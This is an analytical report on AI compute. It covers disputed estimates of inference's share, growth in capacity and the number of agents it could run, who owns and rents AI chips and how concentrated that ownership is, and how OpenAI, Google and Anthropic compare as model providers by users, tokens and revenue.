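Articles on AI infrastructure often say that inference takes half, two thirds or 80% of AI compute. The two-thirds figure comes from the consulting firm Deloitte, which forecast that inference would account for roughly that share of all compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Deloitte does not define its unit of compute, and the only reference it gives for the three numbers is *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), a World Economic Forum article by the chief executive of SambaNova, which makes chips for inference.

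That article has no data on the split either. It says that training outweighed inference by about two to one in 2023, and that an "emerging consensus" expected the two to be roughly equal in 2025 and inference to be larger in 2026. The two-thirds figure isn't there, so Deloitte must have added it. The article is also careless with units, giving the consumption of a rack of Nvidia chips as up to 120 kilowatt-hours a day. A rack of 72 GB200s draws about 120 kilowatts and would use that much energy in an hour.

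McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* uses a clear unit, gigawatts of data centre demand. Its model puts inference at 20.9 gigawatts and training at 23.1 in 2025, with inference rising to 93.3 and training to 62.2 by 2030. Inference's share of AI demand therefore rises from 47.5% to 60%. At McKinsey's growth rates of 35% a year for inference and 22% for training, the two would be about equal in 2026, whereas Deloitte forecast an inference share of two thirds for that year.

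McKinsey's totals are also hard to reconcile with the number of chips. OpenAI had about 890 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025, and at that ratio 16 million H100e would draw 18 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads of 70%, the top of the usual range, would raise this to about 31 gigawatts. McKinsey puts AI demand at 44 gigawatts for the same year. Its model may include capacity that customers have reserved but don't yet use, or older and less efficient hardware. Either way, its split doesn't describe the same stock of chips as Epoch AI's estimates.

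The highest figure in circulation is that inference takes 80% to 90% of AI computing. AIMultiple, a technology research site, gives it in a list of statistics on energy use, but "computing" there could mean electricity, money or calculations, and inference's share of each may differ.

| Inference share | Source | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to training in 2025, larger in 2026 | World Economic Forum | "Workloads", undefined | A chip executive's account of a consensus |
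| Half in 2025, two thirds in 2026 | Deloitte | "Compute", undefined | Forecast |
| 47.5% in 2025, 60% in 2030 | McKinsey | Gigawatts | Model of demand |
| 80% to 90% | AIMultiple | "AI computing", undefined | Estimate, undated |
| About half in 2025, OpenAI's serving only | Epoch AI | Dollars | Reported spending |

Only the last row rests on what a company spent, and it covers one company.

The split can vary widely with the unit of measurement. In Epoch AI's comparison of a year of OpenAI's inference with one training run, inference made up 78% of the combined total in tokens but 55% in arithmetic. Measuring chip time would give a different share again, because decode leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused. Sales of specialised hardware are no better as a guide, because general-purpose chips also do most of the world's inference. Deloitte expected companies to spend over $50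 billion on inference-optimised chips in 2026 and $200 billion or more on general-purpose chips, so counting only the specialised chips as inference would put it at a fifth of spending at most.

The split depends just as much on how "training" is defined. One projection has training shrinking to about 5% of AI compute. OpenAI may already have been at that level in 2025 if "training" means only final training runs. Those runs took 9.6% of its R&D compute spending in 2024. If that proportion held in 2025, when R&D was half of its compute spending, final runs were 4.8% of the total. Nearly half of the remaining 95% was other R&D rather than inference.

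To see how far apart honest estimates could be for the whole world, let *W* be the operating stock, *F* the frontier developers' part of it and *s* the share of *F* that serves users. Let *f* be the fraction of frontier R&D compute that is really inference, and *r* the fraction of everyone else's compute that is inference. Then:

$$\text{inference share} = \frac{sF + f(1-s)F + r(W-F)}{W}$$

If *W* is 16 million, *F* is 6.1 million, *s* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.4 (the illustrative value used above for Anthropic), inference is 42% of the world's compute when *r* is 25% and 82% when *r* is 90%. It reaches half when *r* is 38%, two thirds when *r* is 65%, and 80% when *r* is 86%. None of these values can be ruled out, because nobody has published a measurement of *r*. Frontier serving is 19% of the world's compute in every case, so the global percentage matters less for oversight than it seems to.

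### How quickly capacity is growing

Some growth rates for AI compute measure new supply, and others measure the total stock. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), partly because that period includes the surge in sales in 2023.

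Measuring chips by arithmetic speed alone understates how much inference has changed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index, expressed in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Both matter most for agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, calling tools and reading the results. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, agents' long conversations fill a chip's memory with cached results, and one session may suddenly start several short-lived helpers that each need their own cache.

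By this measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Agentic capacity per unit of arithmetic speed therefore grew about 1.8-fold. If all of the growth came from new chips, chips sold during the year provided 78% of the agentic capacity at the end of the year and 62% of the arithmetic speed.

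So a developer with newer chips has a larger share of the world's inference capacity than its H100e count suggests. This probably applies to OpenAI, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell generation supplied most of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. The frontier developers' share of the capacity to run agents may therefore be higher than their 38% share of operating H100e, but no one has published an estimate of it.

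OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the total is also rising. Together they had 18% of the operating stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with 20% quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. This is more an illustration than a forecast, because spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and once the two companies use most of the supply, they can't grow much faster than it does. It is clearer that their share will rise over the next year or two, because both have signed contracts for several gigawatts of new capacity.

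Demand for tokens seems to be growing faster than any of these. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, and noted that the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, had been growing about tenfold a year. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since a growing share of the traffic may go to small, cheap models. But a persistent gap would push developers to raise prices, steer users towards smaller models or move chips from research to serving. Anthropic has already reduced usage limits at peak hours.

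### How many agents the chips could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, turn the supply of hardware into a number of agents working at the same time. They count as one agent a single, continuously running session of a model like the one behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Their starting point is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips the industry can make. They take projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, work out how many GB300-class chips it could equip, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run:

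$$\text{agents} = \frac{\text{memory shipped}}{\text{memory per chip}} \times \text{agents per chip}$$

A GB300 has about 288 gigabytes of this memory, which must hold its part of the model and the cache for every session it is running. The last term therefore depends on both the size of the model and the length of the agents' work.

The hardware could run about 33 million to 170 million agents with the most capable models of late 2026. Li and Bye estimate that these agents, running day and night, would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, and each agent's 168-hour week equals 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which is 11 to 57 times as many. The choice of model therefore affects the result more than any plausible error in the number of chips.

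These are upper limits because they assume that all of the chips run agents and that data centres are ready to house the chips. To calculate revenue, Li and Bye instead assume that 20% of the compute serves paying customers, close to the 19% estimated above for frontier serving at the end of 2025. At 20%, the number of agents using the best models would fall to between 7 million and 33 million.

At current API prices, that 20% would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which 4% to 8% of the compute could earn at those prices. Extrapolating from revenue, Li and Bye therefore see a risk of too many agents for the available work, whereas Epoch AI's comparison of token growth, published in May 2026, pointed to a shortage of chips. Both the revenue and token trends could continue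 for a while if prices per token fall. If the shortage comes, serving will probably take a larger share of the frontier developers' chips than it did in 2025.

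## Measuring who owns and rents the hardware

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Much of their hardware runs other companies' models, and some of the largest contracts of 2026 went to owners outside the five, so a regulator may not be able to control most of the world's inference through these companies alone.

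### Two measures of concentration

The 71% is a concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few firms. It is easy to understand but ignores how those firms compare with one another. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes this into account by squaring each firm's percentage share, *s*, and adding up the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding the squares of each firm's percentage share. Five firms with 20% each score 2,000, while one firm with 96% and four with 1% each score 9,220, although the top five own everything in both cases. A single owner scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same score.

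Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the 20 million sold. A longform.social article on the same data gives rounded figures for the other four. Epoch AI also estimates the holdings of CoreWeave and xAI.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25.0% | 625 |
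| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5.0% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3% | 18 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 million | 2.8% | 8 |
| Total for these seven | 15.65 million | 78% | 1,265 |

If none of the owners of the remaining 22% is larger than CoreWeave, as seems likely, they add at most 93 points to the HHI, which puts it between 1,265 and about 1,360. Seven or eight equal owners would produce about the same score. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's in-house chips, called TPUs, is also uncertain, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, but using either end changes the HHI by less than 100 points.

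For oversight, the concentration ratio is the more useful measure because it gives the share of hardware that a rule for five companies would cover. The HHI is better for judging how much depends on any one of them, which here is a good deal less than the 71% might suggest.

The upward trend is more certain than the exact level. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's estimate, the share held by the five rose from about 60% to about two thirds. The revision raised both figures by three or four percentage points, so the increase stayed about the same. If the five had the same relative sizes in early 2024 as at the end of 2025, their contribution to the HHI rose from about 970 to 1,240.

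### What the ownership data leave out

Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and notes that this leaves out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, so the five owners' true share may be slightly higher. The data also exclude Nvidia's undelivered inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover where the chips are, and it assigns jointly owned clusters to the technology company involved. For example, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of SpaceX's two large sites in Memphis.

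Coverage is weakest for China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together have just over 5% of the world's compute, but doesn't break that share down by company. The figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e over 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise China's share to between 6.5% and 13%. The hyperscalers would still have 71%, because Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips came from other buyers. Most of the chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia.

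Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which US rules allowed as of early 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents chips through Oracle's cloud, and Epoch AI counts them as Oracle's.

### Owners, operators and users

As at Abilene, the owner, operator and user of a chip are often three different companies. At the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e, almost all of it rented. That was 48% of the compute used by the five frontier developers.

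The owners also rent from one another. Google has signed cloud deals with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models compete with Gemini, and according to Epoch AI, Google rents capacity from SpaceX. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. If the customer is a model provider, there are two companies, Microsoft and the provider, between the owner of the chip and the person typing a prompt.

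SpaceX became a major provider of rented AI compute within a few months. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates at about 300,000 H100e, more than half of the two sites' combined compute at the end of 2025.

Under the terms in SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. By October the companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the monthly bill will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX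 has delivered all of the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

### How many landlords one developer has

Anthropic's IPO filings are the most detailed public account of a developer's suppliers. Rijo reports that the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion by early November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms of the three big cloud contracts. The figures for the smaller suppliers come from the technology analyst Nick Patience and *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

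| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | Runs to July 2033; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Runs into 2029; either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Runs to April 2036; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Runs to June 2033; Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
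| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | Depends on financing that Nscale had not yet found |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may cancel, because Lambda missed a lease deadline |
| Akamai | about $11.6 billion | Runs for seven years |

Anthropic also signed with CoreWeave in April 2026, bringing its suppliers of computing capacity to at least eight. Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, also leases equipment to Anthropic. OpenAI has similarly spread its contracts, relying mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave before adding Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

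A total for the table would be misleading because some amounts are minimum payments and others are maximums, and they cover periods of about three to ten years. Annual amounts are easier to compare. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $34 billion a year when spread evenly over their terms. SpaceX would receive $37 billion a year at $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX owned less than 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it could receive more from Anthropic in 2027 than the combined average annual minimum for the three largest cloud companies.

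SpaceX's income is much less secure than theirs, though, and most of the spending is well in the future. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out that $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or on contracts that someone has the right to end. Only $4.3 billion of that is due by September 2027.

Public filings do not fully show who rents hardware to AI developers. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with filings by its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found 18 relationships. The two companies named each other in only four of them. Akamai named Anthropic in its filings, for example, but was not named in Anthropic's. Alphabet, Google's parent, disclosed a commitment to provide up to $20 billion in further financing to Anthropic, but called the recipient only "a private company". A regulator that wanted to know where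 a developer's models run would have to require the information from both the developer and its hosts.

### Specialised cloud companies

CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale are often called neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is by far the largest. It had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later, and Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 520,000 by the end of 2025. It had 850 megawatts of power in operation and expected to reach about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

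CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that also holds for compute, those 15 averaged fewer than 57,000 H100e each. Subtracting China and the seven owners in the table of chip holdings leaves a little over 3 million H100e, and neoclouds may own more than half of them. Some belong to national AI projects, which accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025 and were mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Others belong to companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for its own training.

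Many of the neoclouds that rent out hardware are financially weak. Patience reported in November 2026 that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around 15%, a sign that lenders see a serious risk of default. That same week Nvidia, which had supported the neoclouds partly to avoid depending on a few very large buyers, said it would be more selective about helping them. Elon Musk predicted in October that many of the 200 or more neoclouds would fail or merge. His company SpaceX competes with them for customers, but the trouble at Lambda and Nscale gives his prediction some support.

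Hyperscalers are among the few companies that could afford to buy a failed neocloud's chips in bulk, so a wave of failures would probably concentrate ownership further.

### Developers' own data centres

Developers have been trying to depend less on cloud companies that also compete with them. Under Anthropic's plan, called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the sites and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute for five years at a time (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The rent comes to $125.2 billion before interest.

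Anthropic will not own most of this hardware outright. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that had gone to GPUs, at $30,000 to $40,000 each, it would have bought at most about 16,000. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

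Anthropic also ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, which Epoch AI expected would make it an owner of chips in 2026. The apparent target for the year was a gigawatt of TPUs, which would be about 600,000 chips or 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. But Anthropic may end up leasing many of these too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a proposed $36 billion deal, not yet closed in June 2026, in which a company set up for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. An ownership register would then list a financing vehicle as the chips' legal owner, rather than a cloud company or an AI developer, and that vehicle would probably have little information about how they are used.

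### What ownership means for oversight

When a developer rents a cluster, the supplier also has records of it. The supplier knows who the customer is, how many chips it rents and when it pays, and may be able to observe more. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute.

Concentrated ownership does not guarantee that a regulator can check a developer's own account against a cloud company's records. At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers used 6.1 million H100e. About 3.2 million of these were at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which mostly used hardware that their own companies owned. A rule requiring cloud companies to report on their customers would have covered the 48% that OpenAI and Anthropic used, leaving the regulator to rely on the developers' own accounts for the other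 52%. On the same figures, SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1's 300,000 H100e to Anthropic raises the share such a rule would cover to 53%.

A developer that builds and runs its own site can reduce what other companies know about how it uses its chips. Google, for instance, could in principle train and serve Gemini without any other company knowing how it divides its chips between the two. Under Anthropic Direct, outside partners will still run the buildings and lease out the compute, but they may know less about what their tenant is doing than the cloud company they replace, which has its own billing and security systems.

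Relying on landlords has two further problems. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to chips across its suppliers, so each landlord sees only part of the company's activity, and work that one refuses may move to another. Landlords may also be reluctant to act against a valuable tenant. Amazon values its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to pay it. Amazon can be required to keep records, but it should not be expected to volunteer information that could hurt its investment.

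### Is ownership becoming more concentrated?

The case for rising concentration rests on the increase from 63% to 71%, the neoclouds' financial trouble and the hyperscalers' spending plans. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the hyperscalers' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year, with similar growth expected for 2026. But a share of all the chips ever sold changes slowly, so sales to other buyers can pick up well before that share begins to fall.

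That may have happened at the end of 2025. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said that hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of its data centre revenue and that other customers had led its growth. Epoch AI puts the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales that quarter at 53%. Their total share could still hold steady if Google and Amazon installed enough of their own chips. Let *c* be the fraction of all new compute that comes from those in-house chips. Leaving aside AMD and Huawei, the five keep their 71% if:

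$$0.53(1-c) + c = 0.71$$

This gives *c* = 38%. If the world's stock triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will grow by about 40 million H100e. Analysts forecast that over 4 million TPUs will be produced that year. Even if all of them were the latest model, 4 million would provide about 9 million H100e, or 23% of the new compute. To reach 38%, Amazon would have to supply the other 15% with 6 million H100e of its own chips, more than twice everything it owned at the end of 2025. That seems unlikely, so if Nvidia's sales stayed as widely spread as they were in that one quarter, the five's share has probably begun to fall. There is no direct measurement yet because Epoch AI's ownership data stop at the end of 2025.

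The contracts of 2026 also suggest that ownership is becoming less concentrated. SpaceX is aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2, CoreWeave planned to double its power capacity, and Anthropic is leasing outside the three largest clouds. Based on the evidence, concentration is more likely to fall slightly than to keep rising, although failures among the neoclouds could reverse the fall.

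Use of the hardware, by contrast, is becoming more concentrated, because OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's compute. The new companies renting hardware to them are also mostly large, so a list of owners would need only a few more names to keep covering most of the hardware. Seven owners held 78% of it at the end of 2025. The new data centre partners and financing vehicles would be the hardest to add, since some of them do not appear under their own names in any public filing.

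## Measuring who serves the models

Anthropic earns the most revenue from language models, OpenAI has the most popular chatbot, and Google has published the highest token counts, so which of the three is the largest model provider depends on the measure.

The number of users shows how many people a provider's rules apply to. Tokens measure how much text a monitoring system would have to read. Revenue gives more weight to expensive models, which are usually more capable, and compute measures how much hardware it takes to generate the answers.

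OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These counts understate OpenAI's lead, because someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but only some weekly ones. The revenue figures, from You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), are annualised, meaning they extend recent revenue to a full year. The chip estimates in the last row are each developer's fleet at the end of 2025 multiplied by the estimated share used for serving.

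| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | over 1 billion a month (October 2026) | – |
| API tokens per minute | over 15 billion (March 2026) | nearly 32 billion (October 2026) | – |
| Annualised revenue | over $40 billion (August 2026) | – | $65 billion (July 2026) |
| Chips used for serving, end of 2025 | 870,000 H100e | 580,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e |

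### What the token counts include

Google's 32 billion tokens a minute, up from 7 billion a year earlier, covers only its own models and only use through its APIs. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that in May 2026 Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 74 billion a minute, across all its consumer and developer products. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put Google's API rate at 16 billion a minute in the first quarter and 22 billion in the second, so the APIs accounted for 22% to 30% of that total. The rest came from Google's own products, such as the Gemini app and the AI summaries in Search. The total counts tokens in a search summary, which a user may get without asking for one, the same as tokens from an agent writing software.

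OpenAI says its API processes more than 15 billion tokens a minute, excluding ChatGPT, a figure The Stack dates to 31 March 2026. Google's API processed 16 billion a minute in the first quarter, so the two companies' APIs handled about the same amount of traffic in the spring. Using Google's October figure instead would make Google look twice as large.

Microsoft's disclosure is harder to use because it implies only a minimum. The investor Tunguz reports that Microsoft expected more than 250 customers to process over a trillion tokens each in a year. Together they would process at least 250 trillion tokens, or about half a billion a minute, but the true total could be many times higher. Google has similarly reported that nearly 500 customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026. Their combined minimum is only about 7% of what Google's APIs processed in that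 time, if its quarterly rates are a fair guide to the average.

All of these counts come from American companies. A world total would also have to include ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has very heavy traffic.

Even two API counts can measure different things. An agent working through a long task usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. If it takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the input adds up to:

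$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 2{,}550{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The provider can keep the earlier part in its key-value cache, so most of those 2.55 million tokens take little new arithmetic. A provider that counts cached input in full will report about 25 times as many tokens as one that counts each piece of text once. Pichai's single total does not separate cached input from new input, or prompts from answers.

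Reasoning models add another distortion. They write out their working before they answer, often where the user can't see it, and this text can be many times longer than the answer. If a provider's customers switch to such a model, the provider's token count will jump even if they ask no more questions.

Totals also combine models of very different ability. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that Neon, a model Google launched on 18 November 2026, had processed 100 trillion tokens by 4 December. That averages 4.3 billion tokens a minute, or at most a seventh of Google's API traffic if that traffic had not fallen since October. The rest went to other models, including the cheap Flash series that Pichai calls Google's workhorse.

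Multiplying token counts by a cost per token gives a rough estimate of spending. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI had cut its inference cost below $1 per million tokens by January. At that price, 15 billion tokens a minute would cost less than $7.9 billion a year, or under 16% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. API traffic has probably grown since March, but ChatGPT and research must account for most of the compute spending.

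### What revenue includes

You and Bye put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. OpenAI's annualised revenue has since reached about $50 billion, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it had not grown in two months.

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud companies differently, a problem that Pritchard (2026) also raises in *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports*. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and Amazon's share as an expense. When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, OpenAI recorded only its own share of the sales, which was 20% before 2026. If cloud companies still made 20% to 25% of Claude sales in July 2026, as Epoch AI estimates they did in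 2025, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's $65 billion to between $52 billion and $55 billion, which is still more than OpenAI's revenue.

Under terms OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. Use of those models through Microsoft could therefore grow without increasing the revenue OpenAI reports.

China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to an October 2026 finding summarised in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Evli, a Finnish asset manager, gives a figure of about 1%, but for only three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Epoch AI's figure also includes money that firms make from AI indirectly, through cloud services and advertising.

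Models can be widely used and still bring in little revenue. The Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* explains that Chinese companies give away much of their consumer service or sell it cheaply, and earn money from cloud platforms and project contracts. They also earn little or nothing when other companies serve their open-weight models.

### Surveys and panels

Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm, surveys businesses about which models they pay for. In 2025 its surveys put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI among business customers, although OpenAI's total revenue was more than twice Anthropic's at the end of that year. Both could be true because OpenAI earned most of its money from consumers. By March 2026, businesses provided a little over 40% of OpenAI's revenue. If the proportion was the same at the end of 2025, OpenAI's business revenue was running at about $8.4 billion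 a year, compared with $9 billion for Anthropic from all its customers.

That makes Menlo's ranking plausible, but the lead may have been small. Menlo also has a financial interest in the result, since it invests in Anthropic, and its contacts may use its portfolio companies' products more than other businesses do. The survey also leaves out consumers, so its results are better evidence of which provider companies prefer than of where most inference happens.

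The research company Comscore estimates each AI assistant's share of the prompts that US consumers send. ChatGPT's share fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%, and five other assistants shared the rest. Rijo notes that Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or a margin of error. Comscore also counts every prompt equally, whether the answer takes a few seconds or an hour to produce.

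### Direct and cloud-hosted serving

OpenAI and Anthropic each sell access to their models directly and through cloud companies, so requests for the same model may go to different companies.

| How the customer reaches the model | Who handles the request | Who pays for the chips | Who records the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude through Amazon's cloud | Amazon | Anthropic | Anthropic, which pays Amazon a share |
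| ChatGPT or OpenAI's own API | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

In the first and third rows, the developer runs the service, usually on rented chips. In the other two rows, the cloud company runs it, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. A regulator that dealt only with Anthropic would miss the customers whose accounts are with Amazon.

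Epoch AI estimates how much of Claude's business goes through cloud providers, using the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid them as their share of 2025 sales. Anthropic is said to give these providers about half of its gross margin on the sales. If that margin was between 40% and 80%, the providers received 20% to 40% of what customers paid. Epoch AI estimates that sales through the providers were roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue, and accounted for about 10% of the company's total compute.

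That conclusion depends heavily on the margin. Sales of $1 billion imply a margin of 72%. At 40%, the margin reported for Anthropic as a whole in 2025, the same $360 million would imply sales of $1.8 billion, or 40% of revenue. Cloud sales may well have had a higher margin than the company average, but a quarter of revenue looks more like the low end of the range than the middle.

Epoch AI has since lowered its upper bound on the compute Microsoft uses to run its copies of OpenAI's models, from the equivalent of 50% of OpenAI's own fleet to about 25%. OpenAI used only about half of that fleet for serving, so Microsoft may have handled up to a third of all serving of OpenAI's models, measured by compute.

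More clouds now sell both Claude and OpenAI's models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud as providers of OpenAI's models. Still, only five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon) probably handle nearly all requests to the three leading families of closed models, those whose developers keep the parameters private.

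### Hosts and routers for open-weight models

No such list exists for open-weight models, because any company with enough chips can sell access to one. The hosts include the developers, the large clouds, specialists such as Together AI, and much smaller businesses. Hosts of the same model compete mainly on price, speed and reliability, since they are all selling much the same product.

Developers often reach hosted models through a router, a service that offers many of them through a single API. A developer sends the router a prompt and the name of a model. The router looks up which companies host that model, picks one by price, speed or availability, forwards the prompt and passes back the answer. If that host fails, the router can try another, so two prompts from the same program may go to different companies without the developer noticing.

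OpenRouter, the best-known router, handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September 2026, 20 times its volume at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). That is about 14 billion tokens a minute, close to what OpenAI's APIs handled in March. At that rate, OpenRouter would handle less than 5% of the 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter that Exponential View estimated for all providers earlier in the year. OpenRouter also sends requests to closed models, so adding its total to OpenAI's or Google's would count some tokens twice.

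The seven hosts in the EconoTimes headline come from the cryptocurrency industry. Together they processed 7.5 times as many tokens a day in October as in January, but Google's APIs were handling about 200 times as many as all seven combined.

OpenRouter publishes figures for individual models, so it is a popular source for market shares. Bloomberg's count, cited by Evli, puts Chinese models at 48% of OpenRouter's traffic at the end of June 2026, up from around 20% a year earlier. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* gives 56% when it counts only models from identified vendors, and about 61% when it classifies models more broadly by origin. The differences between these figures matter less than who uses a router at all.

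People choose OpenRouter because they want to compare models and switch easily, often to save money. Its data leaves out a bank with a contract for Claude, or someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone. Wing VC, a venture-capital firm, warns that consumer services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao handle far more traffic than OpenRouter. OpenRouter's figures are good evidence that developers who are free to switch are choosing cheap Chinese models, but weak evidence about the market as a whole.

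Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also gives some support for a shift to open models. In it, Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, says use of open-weight models surged in the previous quarter because the leading models were too expensive. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says the cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less.

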